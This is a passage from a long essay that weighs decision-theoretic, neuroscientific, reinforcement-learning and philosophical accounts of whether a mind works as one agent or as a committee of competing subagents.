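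Wentworth generalises the example by proving that any preferences over finitely many options can be those of a committee of this kind, as long as they contain no cycles. The proof gives each member one dimension and places the options so that the committee prefers B to A exactly when B is higher than A on every member's dimension. The smallest number of dimensions that works is the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas.

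The same construction covers choices that depend on history. Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston when arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York when arriving from Philadelphia. Similarly, in financial markets, trade shifts wealth from some traders to others, so what the market as a whole will buy at given prices depends on past trades, although outsiders can't easily exploit this. Since human choices also seem to depend on their history, Wentworth conjectures that a committee of utility maximisers describes most of our behaviour better than a single maximiser would.

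The conjecture goes well beyond the proof, which shows only that a committee could have produced the preferences, not that one did. A single chooser who had never worked out how to compare two things would have the same gaps in their preferences. A strict veto also explains lapses poorly. If the woman at her desk had a subagent devoted to her report, it would veto every reach for the phone.

### Why the committee might merge

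Wentworth later changed his mind about the committee's efficiency. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that its members would do better by agreeing to act as one agent. In their example, the two of them share pizzas and have these utilities.

| Topping | John | David |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

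John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. So if they have mushroom, they can't reach pepperoni by way of anchovy, though both would like to. They could sign a contract to give up their vetoes.

Whether the contract is fair depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose they receive one offer an evening, and over a hundred evenings they have 20 chances to move from mushroom to anchovy and 60 to move from anchovy to pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes, David would gain 2 points on 20 evenings and lose 1 point on 60, ending up 20 points worse off. Wentworth and Lorell propose that John give up his veto and that a random draw, held when they sign, give David a one-in-three chance of losing his. On average, 20 evenings then change from mushroom to anchovy and 20 from anchovy to pepperoni. Each man gains 40 points and loses 20, and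 they eat anchovy as often as before.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that this works whenever a system prefers B to A but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. They also show that a system without such gaps in its preferences already behaves as if it had a utility function. So a committee that keeps making worthwhile contracts should turn into a single utility maximiser.

They acknowledge several weak points. The members plan ahead when they agree to terms but ignore the future when they trade, which is odd unless something else, such as evolution or a designer, sets the terms. The members also need the same expectations about future offers. Thornley, in a comment on the essay, objects that it considers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, the short-sighted veto. He agrees that this rule can leave an agent worse off than necessary. But an agent that also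 refuses anything worse than what it has already given up, like his tenant with the sea flat, avoids the loss without completing its preferences.

By this argument, learning or natural selection would tend to remove wasteful conflict between a brain's parts. How much conflict they remove depends on whether the parts can make deals and keep them. Economists have proved that when neither of two bargainers knows how much the other values a good, they will sometimes miss a trade that would benefit both.

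### Sotala's account of inner conflict

The parts in Kaj Sotala's account have the same problem, because they can't see one another's goals directly. His essay *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* is part of *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series that describes the brain as a set of communicating subsystems. In philosophy, *akrasia* means acting against one's own better judgement, and Sotala explains it as disagreement between subagents. A planning subagent looks for the best course of action, while *protectors*, an idea from a psychotherapy called Internal Family Systems, block whatever resembles a past disaster.

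He gives the example of Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. A protector makes him agree to every request. As an adult he has no time left for his own needs, so another protector keeps him away from people who might ask for something. When that fails, a third brings on exhaustion and depression, which give him an acceptable excuse to say no. The second and third protectors both deal with a problem the first one created, and together the three keep him safe but leave him isolated, exhausted and depressed.

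Sotala connects this to the *basal ganglia*, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. In the model he draws on, different brain systems send bids for or against an action, and strong bids suppress competing ones until one action wins. If someone reaches for her phone whenever she is bored, that habit makes a strong bid. She can weaken it by practising how to notice the urge, which gives a more goal-directed system time to bid for something else. If the alternative feels better, its bid grows.

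He borrows Minsky's explanation of why people have to trick themselves. Minsky once kept himself awake to work on a dull problem by imagining that a rival was about to solve it, which made him angry. He argued that if the part of the mind that works could simply switch off sleep, we would soon wear out our bodies.

The evidence for this account is uneven. The view that brain systems compete in the basal ganglia to select actions is mainstream, but it doesn't imply that those systems have plans or fears. The existence of protectors is harder to test, since one can invent a protector to explain almost any stubborn behaviour after the fact. Sotala also says that the brain gives more weight to bids from systems with more important concerns, and that this amounts to an implicit calculation of expected utility. A mind that did this perfectly would behave as one agent.

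### One learner for each need

Simulations can test whether separate parts are useful. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared two designs for a simulated animal with four bodily needs. The animal lives on a grid with a different resource near each corner and sees only the nine squares around it. Each bodily level starts at 0.5, has a set point of 5 and falls by 0.004 per step. The animal has one life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

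One design is a single neural network that estimates how much future reward each move will bring. As in homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward is the fall in one drive computed from all four needs. The modular design has four smaller networks with about the same total number of adjustable connections, 1.09 million. Each network receives the same information, but its reward depends on only one need. The modular animal adds up the four networks' estimates for each move and usually takes the one with the highest total. Dulberg and colleagues weighted future rewards using the setting that worked best for the single network, so that choice didn't favour the modular design.

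A learner that always takes the move it currently rates highest may settle on a poor routine, so designers usually make it move at random for a while. The experimenters phased out the random moves over periods ranging from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single network did better with longer periods, but the modular animal did at least as well as the best single networks even when the period lasted one step. Their explanation is that whichever network controls the animal takes it to places the other three would not have, and the other three learn from the experience.

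The modular design was also steadier. Across 50 simulated animals of each kind, it settled at the set points sooner than the single network, which overshot them. At step 15,000 the experimenters fixed one bodily level at 20, a value neither design had encountered before. The single network's control of the other three needs got worse and did not clearly recover, but the modular design kept them in balance.

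Part of that last difference may come from the formula for drive. With the exponents Dulberg and colleagues chose, the largest deviation far outweighs the rest. If the other needs are met, correcting a shortfall of 1 unit earns the single network a reward of 1 before the change and only about 0.002 after it, while a module's reward for it stays the same. Giving a single network the plain sum of the four modules' rewards would show how much of the advantage comes from modularity.

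A larger set of simulations, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found that the modular design also coped better as the number of conflicting needs increased. But a single learner can do well in some environments. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), one agent kept two needs in balance while continuing to explore. Modules can also be useful without having separate goals. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* divided a network by function, with some modules specialised in estimating the agent's position and others in steering it. All the modules served one task, and the network learned that task and handled unfamiliar versions of it better than less specialised networks did.

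Dulberg and colleagues' modular animal combines the two views. It has four sets of goals while it learns, but it chooses actions by adding scores on a single scale.

### Competing goals or competing agents

People plainly have conflicting goals, but this does not mean that each goal belongs to a subagent with its own beliefs and plans. This distinction was central to an online discussion of "managed" agency in 2025 and 2026, which began with the post *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*. The post treats a goal that serves another goal as a subagent under supervision. For example, someone who wants caffeine starts a process for getting coffee. If the coffee machine is broken and she settles for tea, the coffee process should stop rather than push her to walk to a café. The post suggests that minds have developed ways of restraining these processes, such as the ability to shut them down.

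Several people who replied thought that this gave human goals too much independence. They argued that planning several steps ahead requires most of the brain's higher areas to work together through a global workspace, a limited store whose contents reach many specialist processes at once. So a brain can plan for only one goal at a time. Other goals still have influence, because thoughts connected with them feel attractive or unpleasant. A person writing a comment online may feel a pull to close the page because criticism hurt last time, and a pull to keep polishing because praise felt good, but neither pull involves planning. On this view, a person is one agent that keeps switching goals, and only the whole person can scheme, sometimes against what she will want tomorrow.

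Others answered that much purposeful processing happens in the background, and pointed to self-deception. People often protect their status without noticing, as if one goal were hiding its activity from another. One participant quoted an example from an essay by Anna Salamon, in which someone trying to save money also wants a pizza, and is tempted to buy it very quickly to avoid noticing the cost. This could be a pizza subagent keeping information from a saving subagent. It could equally be a learned tendency to avoid a thought that has gotten in the way of pizza before.

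Both accounts predict that people will feel torn, so that feeling can't decide between them. An experiment could, by testing whether people find new ways to pursue one goal while they are busy planning for another. Suppose experimenters give people a task that fills working memory, then put a temptation behind a new obstacle that takes several unfamiliar steps to get round. If a subagent that can plan is pursuing the temptation, some people should get round the obstacle anyway, perhaps without being able to explain how. If goals share one planner, people should fall back on routes they already know. Heitmayer's participants moved their leisure to the computer when their phones were out of reach, but this doesn't settle the question, because the computer was a familiar route and nothing kept them from planning.

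Sabotage in advance would be stronger evidence of subagents. A subagent that wanted to sleep late would have reason to leave the alarm unset the night before, even the first time it had the chance. A learned pull towards sleep would produce that behaviour only if an unset alarm had let the person sleep late before, or if she had worked out the plan herself.

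## Integration through a shared workspace and supervisory attention

A middle position accepts that the brain contains many specialists, as Minsky thought, and explains its unity by how they are joined. The psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed a supervisor that influences which of several competing learned actions a person performs. Bernard Baars, also a psychologist, proposed a compatible idea, the global workspace, which is a limited store whose contents reach all the specialists at once.

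### Actions that compete for control

In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) start from the observation that people do most things without paying attention to them. They propose that each well-learned action has a *schema*, a stored routine that can control movement or thought. Schemas form hierarchies. When the schema for driving takes control, it activates schemas for steering, overtaking and slowing down, which activate schemas for braking and changing gear.

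Each active schema has an activation value, which rises when a higher schema activates it, when it suits the person's longer-term motives, and when her surroundings match its *triggers*, the conditions in which the action is appropriate. Schemas that need the same muscles or mental resources suppress one another, and a schema takes control when its activation passes a threshold. Norman and Shallice call this automatic competition *contention scheduling*. When a skilled typist types "very", for example, the movements towards the v and the r compete because both use the left index finger. The movements towards the e and the y use other fingers and can begin while the v is still under way.

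Contention scheduling can run without supervision, but schemas take little account of the future, and none contains information about all the person's needs. Norman and Shallice therefore add a *supervisory attentional system*, which monitors what is going on and affects action only by raising or lowering the activation of particular schemas. They list five kinds of task that need it: planning or deciding, correcting errors, doing something new or poorly learned, doing something dangerous or difficult, and resisting a habit or temptation.

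Suppose, with invented numbers, that a schema takes control when its activation reaches 10, and that while the woman at her desk writes fluently, writing stands at 12 and reaching for the phone at 7. When she gets stuck on a sentence, the writing schema lacks the information it needs, and its activation falls to 8. It then suppresses the phone schema less, which rises to 11, and she picks up the phone. If her supervisory system had added 4 to writing and taken 4 from the phone, the values would have returned to 12 and 7, and she would have kept trying, but only for as long as her attention maintained the adjustment.

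A schema that has taken control also keeps control, even if its activation falls, until it finishes, gets stuck or something switches it off. Scrolling has no natural end, which may be why the woman in Heitmayer's film let her food go cold.

The schemas all compete on a single scale, activation, but activation does not measure how good an outcome would be. Seeing a phone can raise the activation of reaching for it even if the person would get nothing out of it. A brain could therefore settle every conflict on one scale and still have no consistent ranking of outcomes, so the model's single scale does not by itself support the common-currency hypothesis.

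### Slips and errands

Mistakes in everyday action are the most familiar evidence for the model. Norman and Shallice repeat the psychologist James Reason's report of a man who went to his garage to drive to work and found that he had put on his boots and gardening jacket. William James described someone who went to his bedroom to change for dinner and ended up undressed for bed. In both cases the intended action shared its first steps with another routine, which took over when supervisory attention lapsed. Norman and Shallice also report that one of them decided not to take another bite of a rich dessert, but ate it when his attention wandered.

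These stories fit the model well, but they are anecdotes, and Norman and Shallice designed the model with such errors in mind. Hidden motives may also have played a part. The man in the garage may have wanted to avoid work, and that wish, too weak to keep him at home by itself, could have combined with the sight of his boots. This is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute, because one can nearly always find a motive afterwards. Cooper and Shallice's *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities* made part of the theory more precise with a computer model of how schemas compete.

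Brain damage provides a stronger test. Norman and Shallice argue that someone who lost the supervisor but kept contention scheduling should have two opposite problems. The person could not stop a schema that was much stronger than its rivals, and when several schemas were about equally strong, control would pass easily from one to another. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, have both problems. When they are sorting cards by a rule and the rule changes, they tend to keep using the old one even when told that they are wrong. They are also unusually easy to distract, and some use whatever objects are in front of them, a condition called utilization behaviour.

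Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, studied three people with head injuries that involved the prefrontal cortex. All three did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on tests designed to detect frontal damage. The experimenters gave them two open-ended tests. In one, the Multiple Errands Test, they had to run errands in a London shopping street, such as buying a brown loaf and finding out what they needed to know to send a postcard, while following rules such as spending as little as possible. In the other, they had to divide their time among six simple tasks.

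Each task was easy and the tests lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, but all three patients had severe difficulty, typically spending too long on one task. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They concluded that the patients could not bring an earlier intention back to mind after a delay unless something in front of them signalled it. For example, seeing a bakery can remind someone to buy bread, but there is usually no such cue to move on to the next errand.

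The study had only three patients, so it can't establish which part of the prefrontal cortex matters, but it suggests that having goals is separable from keeping one's behaviour in line with them. These patients understood the errands, wanted to do them, and had the separate skills intact, but their behaviour did not follow a plan.

### A shared store of information

According to Baars's *global workspace theory*, the specialists work in parallel and unconsciously, only the most important information enters the workspace, and information becomes conscious by entering it.

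The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues proposed a version based on brain anatomy, in which neurons with long connections link the prefrontal, parietal and temporal cortex. When a signal reaching this network is strong enough, the connected areas excite one another until activity suddenly rises across much of the brain, which they call *ignition*. A weaker signal can pass through several specialists but dies away without igniting the network.

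Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, tested this by showing twelve people a digit for 16 milliseconds. A group of letters appeared around the digit's position 16 to 100 milliseconds after the digit did. When the letters follow closely enough, people do not see the digit, an effect called *masking*. The participants said whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5 and rated how visible it had been, while 128 electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity.

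The ratings tended to cluster near "not seen" or "maximal visibility". Participants mostly failed to see the digit when the letters followed it by 33 milliseconds and mostly saw it when they followed by 66. The average threshold was 44 milliseconds. Some early electrical responses were nearly the same size whatever the delay. A later response, which began about 270 milliseconds after the digit, rose steeply over the same range of delays as the reports of seeing it.

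The most useful comparison held the delay at 50 milliseconds, where nine participants sometimes saw the digit and sometimes missed it, although the display was identical. Their brain activity was the same in both cases until about 270 milliseconds, when it became stronger on trials where they saw the digit. The extra activity seemed to come from frontal, parietal and temporal areas on both sides of the brain. Even when participants reported seeing nothing, they did better than chance at saying whether the digit was larger than 5, so some specialists had processed it without ignition.

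Del Cul and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation with fairly weak statistics, and that people might be able to see a digit without the late activity when they don't have to report it. They also inferred the location of that activity from scalp recordings, which is imprecise. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, recorded from inside the brains of ten patients who saw briefly flashed words. Masked words produced activity in many areas, mostly within the first 300 milliseconds, but without coherent activity between distant areas. That fits the theory's account of signals that fail to ignite the network.

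### The 2025 test against a rival theory

Workspace theory has since faced a much larger test, designed jointly by its supporters and those of a rival, *integrated information theory*. The rival theory identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence its own states in a way that its separate parts could not, and its proponents think this network lies mainly at the back of the cortex. The two sides and neutral researchers agreed in advance what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan before the results, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023).

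Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the outcome in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Their 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes that stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Some had fMRI scans, others had recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Only the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

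Workspace theory did worst on timing. Its supporters had predicted that the prefrontal cortex would ignite briefly when a picture appeared and again when it disappeared, because the contents of consciousness change at both moments. Of 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses. The same analysis found the pair at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it.

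The theory also predicts that the prefrontal cortex carries the contents of experience. A computer program could tell faces from objects about 70% of the time using electrodes there, and more than 95% of the time using electrodes at the back of the brain. But the researchers found no sign in the prefrontal cortex of which face or object the person was seeing. Only the magnetic recordings showed which way a face was turned, barely above chance, and that signal may have leaked from other areas. The theory's prediction that the prefrontal cortex would briefly synchronise with areas specialised for faces or objects failed on the measure agreed in advance, though an additional measure gave some support.

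Integrated information theory also had problems. It correctly predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the picture was shown, but the sustained synchrony it predicted between areas there did not appear. The neutral researchers declined to name a winner, and proponents of both theories published their own interpretations alongside the results.

Ferrante and colleagues note that workspace theorists could revise their claims about which brain areas are involved and keep the basic idea. Supporters could also suggest that people don't always notice when an unimportant picture vanishes. But the change from a face to a blank screen is a clear change in what someone sees, and the theory had predicted a signal there. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, point out that several theories share the predictions that failed, so the test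 counts against a class of predictions more than against one theory. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out the next round of tests in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. It uses monkeys and mice, in which researchers can more easily record from single neurons.

The missing details matter most for whether the brain is one agent. If only broad categories such as "face" reach the prefrontal cortex, the brain's parts share less information than the theory predicts, and some specialized parts could act on details that the rest of the brain never receives.

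### Conflicts over the muscles

The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella has proposed that conscious integration serves mainly to let conflicting plans influence the skeletal muscles, which people can move at will. In *Adaptive Skeletal Muscle Action Requires Anticipation and “Conscious Broadcasting”*, Poehlman, Jantz and Morsella (2012) defend the idea by arguing that many other kinds of integration happen unconsciously. The brain combines the sight and sound of a speaker without the listener noticing. It can also link a cue to a response unconsciously, since people can press the correct button for a cue they did not consciously see. People are unaware of conflicts over smooth muscle, such as the muscle that controls the pupil.

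A swimmer holding her breath underwater, by contrast, can't help being aware of the conflict. One system drives her to inhale while another holds her breath, and both act on the same muscles. Poehlman and colleagues argue that without consciousness only one system could control her behaviour, and she would inhale. With consciousness, they argue, both affect it, so she keeps holding her breath but moves less comfortably than she would if she could breathe. Similarly, someone can keep hold of a cup that is too hot but can't stop feeling the urge to drop it.

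Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige describe the evidence for Morsella's theory as mainly behavioural. In laboratory studies, people who held two incompatible intentions to move reported stronger feelings of conflict than people with compatible ones, but conflicts involving smooth muscle did not have this effect. Critics dispute whether skeletal muscle is special, and the brain can settle many contests over the body without consciousness, as when the typist's left index finger moves from v to r without any feeling of conflict. Morsella could answer that the two keystrokes belong to one plan and only have to take turns, whereas the swimmer's two impulses oppose each other. That seems right about typing, but the theory then needs a clear test for when two plans oppose each other.

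Even if Morsella is right, conscious integration brings the competing plans together without deciding between them. Poehlman and colleagues themselves note that "to combine" need not mean "to resolve". The swimmer is aware of both impulses, but not of whatever process determines which is stronger.

### Shared information and separate goals

The global workspace has the same limitation. Suppose the three subagents that ranked writing, messages and a nap all learn that a friend has sent a message. Each can keep its own ranking, in which case a majority vote among them would still produce a cycle. *Multiagent Models of Mind* treats the workspace as a channel through which separate subsystems communicate. According to Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, workspace theorists justify broadcasting by its flexibility, since any specialist can use the information, and not by a need to arbitrate between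 actions.

A shared workspace could still help the parts bargain, since it could in principle carry information about how much each part values an option. The experiments on masking and on pictures did not test whether it does. The workspace might also hold too little information to support much bargaining. *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* objects that Baars's version stores information passively for a few seconds, which makes it poorly suited to solving complex problems.

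The supervisor is a better candidate for a source of unity, because it can keep behaviour directed at one goal when habits favour other actions. But it needs a goal to work towards, as Norman and Shallice recognised. They define *will* as the supervisor's direction of action. Crediting their colleague Roy D'Andrade, they add that a willed act also requires a "mandated decision", a conscious knowledge that a particular end is to be attained. Their model explains how the supervisor carries out such a decision, but not how the person arrives at it.

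If a second supervisor chose the first one's goals, it would need its own source of goals. If simpler processes choose them instead, as Dennett's answer to the regress suggests, then ambition, boredom and hunger may compete to set the supervisor's goal much as schemas compete to control the hands. The supervisor would then pursue whichever goal won. Norman and Shallice remark that many sports and games seem attractive because they demand strong supervision, and someone absorbed in a game for four hours is supervising her behaviour as effectively as someone absorbed in writing a report. Even if she had meant to write the report, nothing in the model makes either goal more truly hers.

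## Unity through endorsement: Frankfurt, Watson and Korsgaard

Several philosophers think the woman at her desk can make the report more truly her goal than the game by endorsing her motive to work on it. On their view, unity is a relation between a person and her motives, so it doesn't require a single controller in the brain. Her brain could contain a dozen systems that select actions in different ways, and she would still be one agent if she endorsed the motive she acted on.

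### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known version in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as write or scroll. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. For Frankfurt, a person's *will* is the desire that actually moves her to act. She has a *second-order volition* when she wants a particular desire to be her will.

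Some second-order desires are not volitions. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them better. He wants the desire but does not want it to move him to take the drug, and he may take precautions so that it can't.

Frankfurt thinks that second-order volitions distinguish persons from other creatures. He calls creatures without them *wantons*, including all nonhuman animals, very young children and perhaps some adults. A wanton can have conflicting desires and reason well about how to satisfy them, but does not care which of them it acts on.

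He illustrates this with three addicts who have the same bodily addiction and cannot resist it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to be his will. When he takes the drug, the craving moves him against his will, although the craving is literally his own. The wanton addict may want to take the drug and to avoid it, but he has no preference about which desire prevails. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. His will is not free, since the craving would move him even if he wanted it not to, but Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely because he has made the craving his own.

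All three addicts take the drug while the craving lasts, but they would behave differently if it weakened. Frankfurt expects the willing addict to try to strengthen the craving again. The unwilling addict would presumably take the chance to quit, and the wanton would follow whichever desire was then stronger. So if people really do endorse their desires, endorsement should affect what they do when those desires change.

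In his later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) says that a person can either *identify* with a desire she finds in herself, which gives it some place among her priorities, or *externalise* it, which gives it none. He imagines a father who loves his son and feels a sudden urge to kill him. Frankfurt says that the urge gives the father no reason at all to do so, whereas some philosophers would say that it gives him a weak reason, which much stronger reasons outweigh. Frankfurt's view seems to conflict with a single scale of value, on which the urge would have at least a small positive value. But he accepts that such a desire can have great force, even enough to make the person act on it. A common currency in the brain could measure that force without measuring what the person counts as a reason.

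Frankfurt also argues that people can be responsible for a trait they did not produce. Their responsibility depends on whether they now accept it, and they usually do so without noticing. On his account, a phone habit that the woman never chose could still be hers.

### Watson's objection

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that a second-order volition is only another desire, so adding one to a conflict gives none of the competing desires special authority. Suppose the woman wants her desire to write to win, but also wants her desire to scroll to win because she wants to be more spontaneous. If she does not care which of these higher-order desires prevails, she is a wanton about them. She could form a third-order desire in favor of one, but she might be just as indifferent about whether that desire prevails, and so on without end.

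Frankfurt had foreseen the regress. He wrote in 1971 that when someone identifies *decisively* with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question remains. Watson replies that if identifying decisively just means refusing to go any higher, it is arbitrary, and that if the commitment is what ends the regress, higher-order desires are not the fundamental idea. He adds that people deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they would like to act on.

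Watson's alternative, which he traces to Plato, separates motives by their source. Some come from a person's judgements about what is good, while others, such as hunger and anger, arise and persist regardless of those judgements. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet without seeing anything good in it. A person's *valuational system*, in Watson's terms, is the set of considerations that yield her judgement about what to do, all things considered. Her *motivational system* is the set of considerations that move her to act. She acts freely to the extent that the same considerations determine both her judgement and her action.

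An attitude can sound like a value without being one. Someone with a strict upbringing may recoil from divorce even though she sees no reason to stay in her marriage. Watson therefore counts as a person's values only the principles and ends that she would say, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, define a good life. These can be hard to identify, because a strong desire may temporarily change what she thinks worth doing. The woman at her desk may sincerely judge at ten past nine that a break is best, and at noon that it wasn't.

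According to Watson, a person cannot step back from all her values at once, because she can reject some only from the standpoint of others. He allows that her values may conflict in ways she cannot resolve, but he suspects that someone split severely enough to have two standpoints has none.

Watson's account has problems too. In 1987 he conceded that people sometimes fully embrace a course of action without judging it best. His introduction to *Free Will* also grants that neither his account nor Frankfurt's deals with indoctrination. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the rulers train citizens to want exactly the lives they lead. The citizens may be unified, with motives, endorsements and values that agree perfectly, but it is hard to call them free.

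### Decision, satisfaction and ambivalence

Frankfurt tried twice more to stop the regress. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, thinks that both attempts stop it, but that neither gives sufficient grounds for being a person.

The first attempt treats identification as a decision, like the decision to stop checking a sum. Someone who adds up her expenses three times and gets £1,240 each time can stop without being arbitrary. According to the lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, she need not be certain that another check would agree. She decides that no further checking is warranted. But a sum has a correct answer whether or not she stops. It is less clear what a person checks when she examines her desires, unless she is checking whether their objects are worth having, which is Watson's view.

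Frankfurt later gave up the idea that identification is a decision, partly because people can make decisions without knowing it. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he proposed that a person identifies with a desire when she has a higher-order desire in its favour and is *satisfied* with that higher-order desire, meaning she has no tendency to change it. Satisfaction isn't a further desire, so it needs no endorsement. But Michael Bratman, who explains unity by plans over time, objected that a depressed or exhausted person may also have no tendency to change. In Sotala's example, Eric withdraws into exhaustion because he can't refuse requests, and he might count as satisfied because of that exhaustion.

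Frankfurt calls someone *wholehearted* when she is fully resolved about which side of an inner conflict she is on, even if the conflict continues. A wholehearted writer may want to check her phone all morning, so wholeheartedness is compatible with a brain whose controllers disagree. Wholeheartedness does exclude *ambivalence*, in which she has not settled where she stands, and Frankfurt regards this as a defect. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, reply that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing. An emigrant who never settles whether leaving was right might stay closer to both countries than someone who has taken a side. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* goes further and proposes an ideal of humility, on which the self is multiple and precarious.

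### What the agent does

David Velleman asked in 1992 what role the agent plays when someone acts. In the usual philosophical account, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes a movement. These are all events inside the person, and the person herself seems to do nothing.

Velleman describes meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. They raise their voices, he makes cutting remarks, and they part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had led him to decide to end the friendship, and that this decision produced the remarks. He had a motive, a decision and behaviour that carried it out, as in the usual account of action, but he may feel that his resentment was speaking, not he. If the usual account describes this case as fully as it describes deliberately ending a friendship, it leaves something out.

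Velleman argues that whatever plays the agent's part must be something a person can't disown while remaining an agent. She can step back from resentment, ambition or a second-order volition and ask whether to act on it. But in asking, she is looking for good reasons, so she can't also step back from her concern for reasons. He concludes that the agent's part is played by a motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which adds its strength to whichever other motive seems to have the best reasons behind it. This account avoids putting a smaller person inside the head, but the outcome still depends on the relative strength of the motives, so the desire to act on reasons may be outweighed.

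In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) denies that "the self" names any single thing. In his view, a person thinks of several different things in the first person, including what governs her behaviour, what connects her with her past and what she has in mind when she feels ashamed of herself. If he is right, a brain that lacks one of these may still have the others.

### Korsgaard's argument

Christine Korsgaard makes unity something that people achieve by acting. Her argument, which she develops most fully in her 2009 book *Self-constitution*, runs roughly as follows:

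1. A person has one body, so she can't do two incompatible things at once. She also can't avoid choosing, since sitting still would be a choice too.
2. When she notices that she wants incompatible things, she has to decide between them. Waiting to see which desire proves stronger would be predicting what she will do, not deciding it.
3. To decide, she needs a reason to favour one desire, and that requires a principle, such as "finish what I have promised before I rest".
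4. The principle has to be general. If she committed herself to nothing beyond the impulse of the moment, nothing would distinguish her from that impulse.
5. A movement is her action only if it comes from her as a whole and not from a force within her. A principle for choosing among all her desires stands for the whole.
6. By choosing on such a principle, she therefore makes herself the unified agent to whom the action belongs.

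Korsgaard calls this *self-constitution*. It sounds paradoxical, since an agent seems to need to exist before she can make herself. Korsgaard compares the agent to a living thing. A giraffe keeps itself in existence as a giraffe by eating leaves and doing the other things giraffes do, and no finished giraffe has to exist before this activity begins.

A contest between impulses could settle what a single body does, so having one body does not by itself require a principle or a common scale of value. Korsgaard's argument depends on how the problem looks to someone deliberating, who can't treat her own choice as a contest she is watching. It therefore has little bearing on the times when the woman picks up her phone without noticing.

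*Practical Identity and Practical Principles (2019)* criticizes this reliance on the deliberator's point of view. It reads Korsgaard as holding that people may find no self when they study themselves as objects, yet must act as if they had one when they decide what to do. It argues that this position is incoherent, because ethical principles may be valid only if a lasting self actually exists.

### Combat and constitution

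Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, contrasts two models of the soul. In the *Combat Model*, which she attributes to David Hume, reason and passion are separate forces that struggle for control, and the winner moves the body. It is hard to say where the person is in this model. If she is one of the two forces, the other's victories are not her actions, and if she is neither, she is only the place where they struggle.

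Korsgaard finds in Plato and Kant a *Constitutional Model*, in which the parts of the soul have different jobs. Plato compared the soul to a city. Appetite makes proposals, as citizens might petition for a new road. Reason decides whether to act on them, and spirit, the part that feels anger and pride, carries out the decision. A city builds a road when its government approves the plan, but not when some residents build an identical one on their own. Korsgaard argues that, in the same way, an action belongs to a person when it comes from that person's constitution.

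Contention scheduling, in which learned actions compete by strength of activation, fits the Combat Model. A supervisor that strengthens some of these actions looks more like the government in Korsgaard's Constitutional Model, although it only adds to their activation and the actions still compete. A brain might therefore combine features of both models.

Acting on principle also does not guarantee coherent preferences. The tenant whose choices between flats were circular was following a general rule that she might well endorse. Korsgaard could reply that a rule that leads her to undo her own choices makes her ineffective and is therefore a poor constitution. That reply requires her to be consistent, in addition to requiring that her actions come from the whole of her.

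### Bad actions and the shmagent

If an action has to come from the whole person, and good principles are the ones that unify her, it is hard to explain how anyone can act badly. A thief who acted on a bad principle would seem not to have acted at all, so nobody could blame him. Korsgaard answers that bad actions are defective actions, as a house with a leaking roof is a defective house but still a house. Following Plato, she ranks souls by how well their governing principle unifies them. The worst is the tyrannical soul, ruled by a single obsessive desire.

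Korsgaard's critics doubt that wickedness and disunity go together. A swindler who plans for years, keeps his temper, resists distraction and approves of his own greed seems more unified than a kind person who dithers. *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls* concludes that her account can't explain evil actions or evil people. Fritz McDonald argues that it leaves too little room for responsibility when people act wrongly or irrationally, and he recommends that followers of Kant adopt something like Frankfurt's view instead. Frankfurt's view can account for the swindler because he has the will he wants.

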